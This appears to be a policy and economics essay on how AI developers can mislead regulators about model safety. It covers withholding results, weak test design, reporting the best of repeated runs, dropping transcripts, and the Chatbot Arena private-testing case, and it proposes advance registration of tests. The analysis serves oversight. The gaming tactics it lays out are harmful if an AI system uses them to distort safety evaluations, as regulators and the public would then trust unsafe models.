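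The cost of disclosure can also depend on the result. Suppose that publishing exposes a developer to lawsuits costing *k*θ, so reporting a high hazard costs more than reporting a low one. The safety threshold for publishing becomes 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*). At *k* = 0.5, developers with safety above 0.5 publish and the rest don't, whereas a flat cost of 0.5 would keep all of them from publishing. Liability for harm lowered the developer's bias in the basic game, but liability that depends on what a developer has put in writing discourages disclosure, mostly by the developers whose results matter most.

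### Faked evidence and trusting readers

If developers can inflate their results, publication no longer guarantees that readers learn how safe a model is. Suppose that any developer can overstate *s*, its model's safety, by up to 0.1 without detection. All of them do so, and readers who know this subtract 0.1 from each figure. These readers can still work out the true safety of any model below 0.9, but they cannot tell models above 0.9 apart, because all of those report the maximum score of 1. Readers who take the figures at face value overrate most models by 0.1.

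Unravelling also fails if some readers don't think about why a result is missing. Let a fraction *n* of receivers assume average safety, 0.5, whenever they see no result, while the others reason correctly. A developer at the threshold is then indifferent when

$$t=n\cdot\frac12+(1-n)\cdot\frac t2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\frac{n}{1+n}.$$

If half the receivers are trusting, a third of developers withhold their results. These developers' models have an average safety of about 0.17, but trusting receivers assume an average of 0.5. Even if only one receiver in ten is trusting, developers withhold the worst 9% of results.

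In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then chose an action. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected, to compare beliefs with behavior. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about how receivers would respond. Those beliefs were accurate on average, so senders were right to expect that they would benefit from withholding bad news.

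Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Feedback might therefore teach people to be more suspicious, although practice did little to help receivers in Cai and Wang's cheap-talk game. Readers of AI safety reports get hardly any feedback. A customer rarely learns what an unpublished test found, and may never learn that the test existed.

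A developer required to publish a bad result can still bury it in a complicated report. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders made them needlessly complicated more than half the time. This helped the senders because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting complicated reports. Receivers could have been overconfident, or could have failed to ask why a sender would make a simple fact hard to read. A regulator with technical staff and several weeks can find a bad result in a two-hundred-page system card, but a customer choosing between two products in an afternoon probably won't.

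### When good news goes unpublished

Developers with good results sometimes keep quiet too. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) explains how this can happen when the audience has some information of its own. Suppose that every model with a safety level above 0.4 passes a certain test, and a developer can prove only that its model passed. Customers also hear from other users, whose reports tend to be better for safer models. If customers suspect that only a developer near the pass mark would advertise a pass, they will estimate the safety of any model with an advertised pass at 0.4.

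In Harbaugh and To's example, a silent developer with safety *s* gets an average rating of (1 + *s*)/3, which is 0.47 for a model that barely passes and 0.63 for one with a safety of 0.9. Every developer that passed therefore does better by saying nothing, and since nobody advertises a pass, nothing contradicts the customers' suspicion. There is also an equilibrium in which every developer that passed says so. It becomes the only one if the pass mark is above 0.5 or the laboratory adds a second mark at 0.6.

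Harbaugh and To found that economists with doctorates used titles such as "Dr" or "Professor" less often in departments with doctoral programmes. In voicemail greetings, 6 of 128 used a title, against 33 of 121 in departments without such programmes. On course syllabuses, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. They also cite restaurants that do not display their A grades for hygiene. A leading AI developer might similarly leave an easy test out of its system card because passing it is unremarkable. This explanation is less convincing for difficult tests of dangerous capabilities, where a good result would be impressive.

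Unravelling also requires that somebody in every silent group would gain from full disclosure. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) studied games in which nobody would, and proved that these have a wide range of equilibria, from full disclosure to none. For example, if a buyer proves exactly what a product is worth to them, the seller will charge that amount, and the buyer will gain nothing from the purchase. An AI developer would be in the same position if it showed a regulator exactly how much safety work it could afford and the regulator then demanded all of it. The result applies better to disclosures about a developer's finances than to disclosures about its models' hazards, because the developer of a safe model normally gains when a regulator learns that the model is safe.

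### How the option of silence changes what developers do

The discussion so far has treated the model's hazard as fixed. But a developer that can hide bad outcomes also has a reason to take more risks in building the model. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) illustrates this with an agent who chooses between two projects. One always produces an outcome worth 4, and the other produces 0 or 6 with equal chance, for an average of 3. An observer cannot see which project the agent has chosen. As in Dye's model, the agent may or may not obtain proof of the outcome. The agent cares only about what the observer believes the outcome to be.

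Suppose a developer can train a model by a reliable method, which yields a safety level of 4, or a riskier one, which is equally likely to yield 6 or 0. If customers expect the reliable method, they assume a safety level of 4 when the developer publishes no result. A developer that secretly uses the riskier method can publish a 6 if it gets one and can prove it, and withhold a 0, so that customers still assume 4. With an even chance of obtaining proof, its expected rating is 4.5, higher than the 4 it would get from the reliable method, so customers cannot keep expecting that method. Whenever the chance of proof is one half or less, the only equilibrium is for the developer to use the riskier method. Customers know this and rate its models at 3 on average. The developer and the model's users are both worse off than if the developer could commit to the reliable method.

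Ben-Porath and colleagues also showed that an agent that cares only about the observer's beliefs always gets at least half of what the best project would give it, and in some cases barely more. If a quarter of its payoff depends on the true outcome, it gets at least 75%. A developer that will suffer from its own accidents therefore has less incentive to gamble, but still has some.

A critic who can publish bad outcomes changes which project the developer chooses. If the two are equally likely to obtain proof, the developer chooses the best project. The developer takes too much risk if it has better access to the evidence than the critic, and too little if the critic has better access. AI developers usually know far more about their models than their critics do, so excessive risk is the more likely problem. Giving outsiders access would help even before they published anything, because it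 would influence which model the developer chose to build.

One remedy, requiring developers to publish every result they obtain, can discourage them from testing. Suppose that a developer can learn how safe its model is by paying 0.05 for a test, that customers cannot see whether it did so, and that it cares only about how safe customers rate the model. If the duty to publish is perfectly enforced, customers know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, and they rate its model 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average but has paid 0.05 for the test, so nobody tests.

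Suppose instead that developers had no duty to disclose their results, and customers still took silence to mean 0.5. A developer could then test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. This would raise its average rating to 0.625, a gain well worth the price of the test, so every developer tests. Customers realise this and treat silence as a sign of a bad result, which leads developers to publish all their results. In this example, every result becomes public under the voluntary rule and none does under the compulsory one. Developers would prefer the compulsory rule, since it leaves them with 0.50 rather than 0.45.

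The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this trade-off in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). For any given amount of information, consumers are better off if firms have to reveal it. But firms gather more information when they can withhold bad findings, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The two rules lead to the same result if a firm has to pay for all the harm its product causes, even when it is not at fault.

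The numerical example exaggerates the danger for AI because it ignores the developer's interest in accuracy. In the basic game, a developer gains 0.083 on average when the regulator knows its model's hazard, so it would pay for any test that cost less than that, even if it had to publish the result. Developers also need tests to fix their models. The risk is greatest for expensive tests of hazards that would mainly harm other people. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by requiring developers to run the tests as well as publish the results. For SB 53's quarterly summaries, the developer chooses which tests to run.

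### What AI developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, using 100 yes-or-no indicators such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Two team members scored each company independently on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The models included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so the scores describe practice in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

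The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The overall score is a poor measure of hidden hazards because many of the indicators cover things like data sources, energy use and customer numbers. The indicators on testing and safeguards are more relevant.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
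| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| A list of the safeguards trained into the model | 8 |
| Tests of how well those safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

At release, companies were three times as likely to publish capability results as risk results. The four that published risk results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. Capability scores help to sell a model, they say, while reports of risk may invite lawsuits. The disclosure models predict this pattern when the developer wants a favourable opinion. But to meet the risk indicator, a company must both run the tests before release and report the results at release.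 A company that fails it may have hidden its results, published them late or never run the tests, and the score does not show which.

The figures on repeating tests are relevant to whether developers can fake the evidence. Outsiders who lack the code and prompts can't easily check a published score, even when anyone can use the model. Most of the numbers in system cards therefore fall somewhere between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The last row of the table matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

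The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would get credit only for useful information. The mix of companies also changed. All 14 companies submitted their own reports in 2024, but only 7 of 13 did in 2025, and the team had to compile the other 6. Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

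Sometimes developers publish a system card late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none was needed because it was not a frontier model. Exempting minor releases saves effort on models that add little risk, but it also makes silence harder to interpret, because readers no longer know whether to expect a result. Even a one-page statement of which tests the developer ran and which it skipped would remove most of that doubt.

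Developers also cite security and trade secrets, which can both be genuine costs of disclosure in Verrecchia's sense. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help others do the same, and training details could help a rival. These reasons justify withholding the method more often than the conclusion. A company can report that its model gave substantial help with a weapon without reproducing the prompts. Similarly, Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the point for disclosing them.

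Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that most of the variation comes from companies' own choices rather than from pressures on the whole industry. That conclusion may be too hasty, because companies differ in what they gain or lose by disclosing information. IBM spent about $10 million on its model and sells to businesses, which may demand documentation. OpenAI and Google have more to lose by revealing how they train their models. But these differences don't easily explain why xAI received no points for disclosures about risk while Anthropic and OpenAI, its direct competitors, met three of the five risk indicators.

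### What an omission says about intent

An omission can mislead readers even if the developer didn't intend it to. A regulator that wrongly assumes an average hazard will regulate too strictly or too leniently, whether the developer hid the result, forgot it or never had it. Intent matters for blame and for predicting what the developer will do next, but silence is weak evidence of an intent to mislead. In Dye's model with *p* = 0.5, a reader who accused every silent developer of concealment would be wrong about 71% of them, because they have no result to hide.

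The index offers some evidence that omissions can be innocent. After the team sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points. At least some of the missing information was evidently harmless enough to release when asked. Readers can also miss what is already public. For the six companies that submitted no report, an AI agent found relevant information that the human researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

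Stronger evidence would show that the developer had the result and chose whether to publish it based on what it showed. A break in a regular series of published tests suggests this, as does reporting a test only for the models that do well on it, but the developer may have changed the test or found a fault in it. Internal messages and staff testimony can settle the matter, but outsiders seldom see them unless an employee or a court makes them public. A regulator can find out sooner by asking the developer directly whether it ran the test. If the developer has to answer, it can no longer leave open whether it has a result without lying.

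## Choosing which tests to run and which results to show

A developer usually decides which tests to run, so it can steer a regulator towards approval even if it answers every question about those tests truthfully. It might pick a test that many unsafe models pass, or run a test several times and report only the best result.

### Designing a test to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how someone can influence another person's decision by designing the test that informs it. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which witnesses and forensic tests to include in an investigation but must report the full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that best serves the prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge is rational and knows what the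 prosecutor is trying to do.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that wants approval whether or not its model is safe. Suppose 40% of models are safe, and the regulator approves a model only if it is at least 80% sure the model is safe. This is the right rule if approving an unsafe model does four times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. The regulator refuses every model if there is no test, and approves 40% of them if there is a perfect one.

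The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe model and one in six unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, all 40 safe ones pass, along with 10 of the 60 unsafe ones. A pass then makes the regulator just sure enough to approve:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6\times\frac16}=0.8 .$$

The regulator approves half of all models, even though it knows that only 40% are safe. No other test could get a larger share approved. The regulator approves a model only if it thinks the model is at least 80% likely to be safe, and by Bayes' rule its estimates after the test must average 40%, its prior, so it can approve at most half. The regulator gains nothing from this test if each safe approval is worth 1 and each unsafe one is worth −4, because the 40 safe and 10 unsafe approvals per 100 models add up to zero. A perfect test would have been worth 40.

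Failing this test proves that a model is unsafe, while passing it makes the regulator just confident enough to approve it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender's best test has this form under fairly general conditions. A developer might approximate such a test by using only simple prompts and a few attempts to check whether its model will help with a cyberattack. A model that helps is clearly hazardous, but many hazardous models would pass because nobody tried hard to get them to help.

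A regulator can get a better test by committing to a stricter standard. If it approved only models it was at least 95% sure were safe, the developer's best test would pass about 3.5% of unsafe models and be worth about 32 out of a possible 40 to the regulator. But the regulator would have to keep to that standard even when it is 90% sure a model is safe and would rather approve it.

The developer gains from a weak test here because the regulator's decision jumps from refusal to approval at a threshold. In the basic game, where the regulator can choose any level of strictness, the developer would choose a perfect test because it gains on average when the regulator is better informed.

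### When the developer tests in private

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer publicly commits to a test and cannot alter or hide the result. If it could relabel a fail as a pass, the regulator would have no reason to believe its report and would refuse every model. Hiding a result is less of a problem when everyone knows which test the developer ran and nobody can fake a result. A developer that passed would show its result, so the regulator can infer a fail from silence (known as unravelling). The developer therefore mainly needs the regulator to know which test it ran. Clinical trials come close to this, because major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling any patients.

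AI developers do much of their testing in private. Three recent papers examine how much of a sender's advantage in persuading an audience remains when the sender, here the developer, cannot fully commit in advance to which tests it will run and to reporting the results. The assumption in all three is that the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), the sender already knows the state, cares only about which action the receiver takes, and may make any true statement. The receiver chooses from a finite set of actions. Titova and Zhang proved that the sender can do as well as with commitment if and only if at least one of the sender's best outcomes under commitment meets two conditions. The receiver's action in each state must not be random, and the sender must do at least as well in each state as it would by proving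 that state. The example with safe and unsafe models fails the first condition because the regulator approves an unsafe model one time in six.

When safety has more than two levels, vague but true evidence can take the place of commitment. Suppose a model's safety *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the regulator approves a model if it expects *s* to be at least 0.7. Every developer whose model is above 0.4 proves only that "safety is at least 0.4". These models average 0.7, so the regulator approves 60% of all models, compared with 30% if it knew each model's exact safety. The group does not unravel, because a developer at 0.9 already has approval and would gain nothing by proving more. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the regulator expects.

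*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) considers a sender that starts out uninformed and designs its tests in private. Chance determines how many tests it can run, and the receiver never learns the number. The sender then chooses which results to show. Arieli and Stewart proved that some equilibrium still gives the sender its full commitment payoff if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing" action. The receiver would choose such an action under some belief, and the sender likes it no better, in any state, than any action in the commitment solution. Refusal is a punishing action for a developer that always wants approval.

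In this equilibrium, the developer repeats one test as often as it can and reports the best result. The regulator expects this, so the test has to be harder. In the example with a prior of 0.4, suppose half of developers can run the test once and half can run it five times. The test can then pass only about 6% of unsafe models on each run, whereas a single public test could pass 17%. If the regulator knew the test had been run only once, a pass would make it 92% sure that the model is safe. Because the pass may be the best of five, the regulator is only 80% sure, and it approves half of all models as before.

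In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender with partial commitment. The sender runs one test in public, then privately runs up to some maximum number of further tests and reveals only the results it chooses. They assume that the sender cares only about the receiver's action, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that one public test is uniquely best for the sender. Under these assumptions, if the receiver knows the maximum, the sender gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. It can run all its remaining tests as uninformative ones and publish every result, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

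If the receiver doesn't know the maximum, the outcome depends on the beliefs that the best public test produces. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender would gain nothing by proving any state the receiver still considers possible.

- The first covers games in which the states can be ranked so that better states make the receiver favour the actions that the sender prefers. If every belief produced by the best public test is credible, some equilibrium gives the sender its commitment payoff, however uncertain the receiver is about the number of further tests. If even one belief is not credible, the sender falls short in every equilibrium for some distributions of that number.
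- The second theorem does not need the ranking. The sender falls short in every equilibrium if there is a state that it would strictly rather prove than leave the receiver with any belief that the best public test produces in that state. The receiver must also give appreciable probability to enough different maximum numbers of further tests.
- The third theorem states that if the receiver is almost certain of the maximum, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly its commitment payoff.

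When the regulator can only approve or refuse a model, it can take the published test result at face value, because the developer has nothing to gain from further secret tests. After a pass the developer already has approval, and after a fail the regulator is certain that the model is unsafe. This changes when the regulator can also allow a restricted release. Suppose that one model in four is safe, and that a restricted release is worth 2 to the developer and a full release 3. The regulator allows a restricted release if it is at least one-third sure that the model is safe, and a full release if it is at least two-thirds sure. The developer's best public test leaves the regulator either certain that the model is unsafe or exactly one-third sure that it is safe, which is enough for a restricted release. But the developer could then secretly run a conclusive test and publish the result only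 if the model proved safe. Because the developer cannot prove that it stopped testing, a regulator that suspects a secret test treats the absence of a second result as evidence that the model is unsafe. It becomes less than one-third sure that the model is safe and refuses even the restricted release.

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem is more favourable to this developer because it lets the regulator draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure, even disbelieving proof that a model is safe. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to accept such proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, a developer that cares only about the regulator's action must meet the same credibility condition. Dai and colleagues' assumption is more realistic when a test is conclusive, since a regulator could hardly justify ignoring proof, but few safety tests of AI models are conclusive.

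### The best of several tries

The regulators in these models may not know how many tests a particular developer ran, but they know how likely each possible number is. A true result can badly mislead a regulator who doesn't know these probabilities.

Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If the developer runs the test once and reports a pass, the regulator should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, sure that the model is safe. Now suppose that the developer runs the test five times, with independent results, and reports one pass if it gets any. A safe model almost always passes at least once. An unsafe model does so with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The regulator should therefore be only about 55% sure:

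$$\Pr(\text{safe}\mid\text{at least one pass in five})=\frac{1-0.1^5}{(1-0.1^5)+(1-0.7^5)}\approx 0.55 .$$

| Tries | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once | Correct belief after one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.51 |

A regulator that does not know about the other four tries will keep its estimate at 0.75. If it approves models at 0.7 or above, it will approve 83% of the unsafe ones while believing it approves only 30%.

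All five results would have been much more informative than a single try. The regulator should be more than 99% sure that the model is unsafe if it passed once and failed four times, and more than 99% sure that it is safe if it passed all five times. When the developer reports one pass and omits the four failures, the regulator sees moderate evidence that the model is safe, even though the full results are strong evidence that it is unsafe.

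Repeated testing by some developers can also hurt those that test only once. Suppose a regulator must be 70% sure that a system is safe before approving it. If the regulator thinks that one in five developers runs the test five times and the others run it once, a reported pass makes it only 69% sure, so it would refuse even a developer that passed its only test.

A developer can also try different tests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks, so even an unsafe model has many chances to do well on at least one. Extra tests help the developer less if they measure nearly the same thing, because a model that fails one will tend to fail the others.

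Dropping individual results from a large test can be harder to notice than dropping whole tests. Suppose that safe models refuse 90% of harmful requests and unsafe ones refuse 60%. A developer sends 3,000 harmful requests to an unsafe model, which refuses 1,800 and complies with 1,200. If the developer deletes 1,000 of the transcripts in which the model complied, 2,000 remain, and 1,800 of them, or 90%, are refusals. The remaining transcripts are all genuine, but they look just like those of a safe model that received 2,000 requests.

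*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) proves that this kind of imitation is the sender's best strategy when the sender has a large set of data and the receiver doesn't know how large. Senders with a bad state and a lot of data benefit by dropping observations until the rest look like the natural results of a better state. Senders with a good state or little data disclose everything, but they are worse off than if the receiver knew the truth, because the receiver suspects them of imitation. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Communication and Signaling* (2024), shows that the outcome approaches full information as the receiver becomes more certain of how much data the sender started with. If the regulator knew that the developer had sent 3,000 requests, it would see that a third of the results were missing.

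### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and developers advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

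To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other developers' models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance. A developer able to retract the lower score could have kept only the higher one. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are roughly normal, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

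Some of the benefit of choosing among different versions is real, because the developer may release a better model. But the highest score also tends to be the luckiest, and readers who see only that score cannot separate luck from improvement. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their study shows that Meta could choose among them but not how much this raised its published score. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the result for identical copies does not depend on anyone's motives.

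Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out models before release. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on how many versions each provider can test at a time, such as three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a provider tested to get its best score.

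### Choosing a flattering safety test

A developer can get a good safety result without making its model any safer by choosing a test on which more capable models automatically do better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The researchers combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score and compared it with models' results on various safety benchmarks, mainly using 26 chat models. Many of the safety results closely followed capability. The rank correlation with the capability score was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations and had been used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two "alignment" measures were about as closely related to capability as the capability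 tests were to each other.

A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may make fewer accidental errors, though such models could also do more harm if misused. But a developer can expect a better score from almost any larger model, so a record score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, and no evidence that safeguards have kept up with the new capabilities.

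The models in that study are now old, and later work complicates its conclusion. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Whether R-Judge results correlated with capability depended on the scoring method. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16.

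R-Judge's official score can also reward a model that shows no judgement. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, so it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record.

The choice of benchmark could also reverse a model's ranking. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising safe cases on R-Judge. A developer could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. No single score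 can therefore represent an agent's safety. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark and treat all their analyses as exploratory.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety scores and capability are only partly correlated, and that safety training has reduced agents' vulnerability by more than their general improvement would predict. *Safetywashing* should not be read as saying that safety scores always follow capability.

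It is harder to find out how often developers hide bad safety results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare a developer's figure with. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cannot show how many results went unpublished, and different test settings could explain many of the disagreements.

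*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that published research is biased in both directions. Academics have reason to publish attacks that break a model's safeguards and leave failed attacks unpublished. Developers have reason to report the defences they tested and omit attacks they never tried or whose results would be awkward to disclose. None of these studies documents a developer running a safety test several times and publishing only the best run. An outsider would need the developer's internal records to establish that.

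### What the antidepressant records showed

Medicine has such records. Drug companies must register the trials they intend to use to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency knows about trials that never appear in a journal. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how, in 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check the published evidence on antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

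| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The published trials also exaggerated the drugs' average effect by 32%. The journals gave a misleading picture partly because some trials were left out, and partly because 11 of the 14 published trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable were presented as positive.

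*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes how this happened in a larger set of 105 trials, made up of Turner's 74 and 31 trials of newer drugs. Ten negative trials appeared positive in print because their reports omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. The change came to light because the FDA held the original plans. Subtracting Turner's figures from the totals shows that companies published 11 of the 16 negative trials of newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 in Turner's set, which suggests some improvement.

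Readers could not have spotted the missing trials from the journals alone. Researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its precision and tends to look lopsided if small studies with bad results are absent. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* found no visible asymmetry in the published data for any of the 12 drugs. But the drugs' estimated effects were between 10% and 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data.

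The antidepressant case also shows that a register helps only people who can see it. The FDA had the full record while doctors relied on the journals. A legal duty to report results does not guarantee prompt reporting either. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that only 40.9% of trials legally required to report their results met the one-year deadline.

### Registering AI tests in advance

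A similar register for AI would require a developer to record, before testing, which tests it will run, how many times, how it will score them and which results would change its decision. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes much the same for red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its list of what to record includes the categories of harm, the sampling strategy and how rare a failure the test should be able to detect.

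*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes registering analysis plans in advance as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Registration matters because the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it in the paper's own tests, which compared models' safety with and without the software that turns them into agents. The study also shows that registration is feasible, since it recorded 29 analysis choices in advance and reported where it departed from the plan.

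Developers have good reasons to want some freedom in choosing which tests to run and which results to publish. AI models change much faster than drugs do. A test that was difficult last year may be too easy now, and a tester who discovers a new way round a model's safeguards should pursue it even if it isn't in the test plan. Tests can contain bugs, and a developer should not have to treat a faulty run as evidence. Some results are dangerous to publish. Developers also constantly test unfinished versions, and publishing every result would overwhelm readers with figures about models that nobody will use.

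A register can accommodate most of these needs. Researchers can add a test or correct a faulty one if they record the change, the date and the reason, and keep the original result. The register could cover only the tests that a developer uses to justify a release, so everyday development would be unaffected. Developers could submit dangerous material in confidence to a regulator or another trusted body. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a developer to state, at a minimum, which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation in advance, in public or with a credible third party.

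Keeping some tests secret from the developer may also help, because the developer could not then train its model on the questions. In a thesis chapter written with Marc de la Barrera and Bumsoo Kim, Gao studied a similar problem in the US Federal Reserve's stress tests of banks. They found that revealing the regulator's full model to the banks is not the best policy, and that the regulator may gain by hiding it when the banks' own models are more precise. An AI register could therefore fix the type of test, the scoring and the number of questions, while an independent body kept the questions secret.

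Registration would solve the best-of-five problem if the register included every run. The regulator would know that a reported pass was one of five results and could ask for the other four. The register would also expose the 1,000 missing requests in the imitation example. Each entry would be useful only if it identified both the test and the exact version of the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI providers published numerical safety results, but no public mechanism tied those results to the version customers were using.

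AI developers could evade a register more easily than drug companies can. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it needs hospitals and patients. A developer can run many AI tests privately in an afternoon, find one that its model passes, and only then register it. If the model passes again, the public record shows one test and one pass, although the correct belief is still about 0.55. Using new questions for the registered run would make this less effective, since the model's luck with the earlier questions would not carry over. Legally requiring developers to log all safety tests would also help, though a regulator would need the power to inspect the logs.

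Even under perfect registration, a developer can design a weak test. Registration supplies the public commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, but with that commitment the developer still gets one in six unsafe models approved. A regulator therefore has to judge whether each registered test is demanding enough, or require every developer to run a core set of tests. A core set would also make models easier to compare, and developers could still add their own tests as new hazards appeared.

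## Safety standards that the developer writes and interprets itself

A register or a core set of tests would show regulators more results, but somebody still has to decide what the results mean. Developers usually conclude that a model falls below a threshold, the level of danger at which their framework calls for extra safeguards. The developer typically chose that threshold, runs the tests and decides how to interpret any unclear wording in the framework. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders accept or reject them. A claim that a model is below the threshold can therefore mislead readers even when every published test result is accurate.

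### How the effective threshold moves

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model with a hazard above *T* = 0.5 until new safeguards are ready. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The delay would cost it *D* = 30. It can instead declare that the model is below the threshold, which costs nothing if that is true. If the model is above the threshold, the denial has an expected cost of *r* = 100 times the excess, because an accident, a leak or an outside test is more likely to expose a large excess than a small one. The developer admits a crossing only when the denial would cost more than the delay:

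$$r(\theta-T)>D\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\theta>T+\frac Dr=0.5+\frac{30}{100}=0.8 .$$

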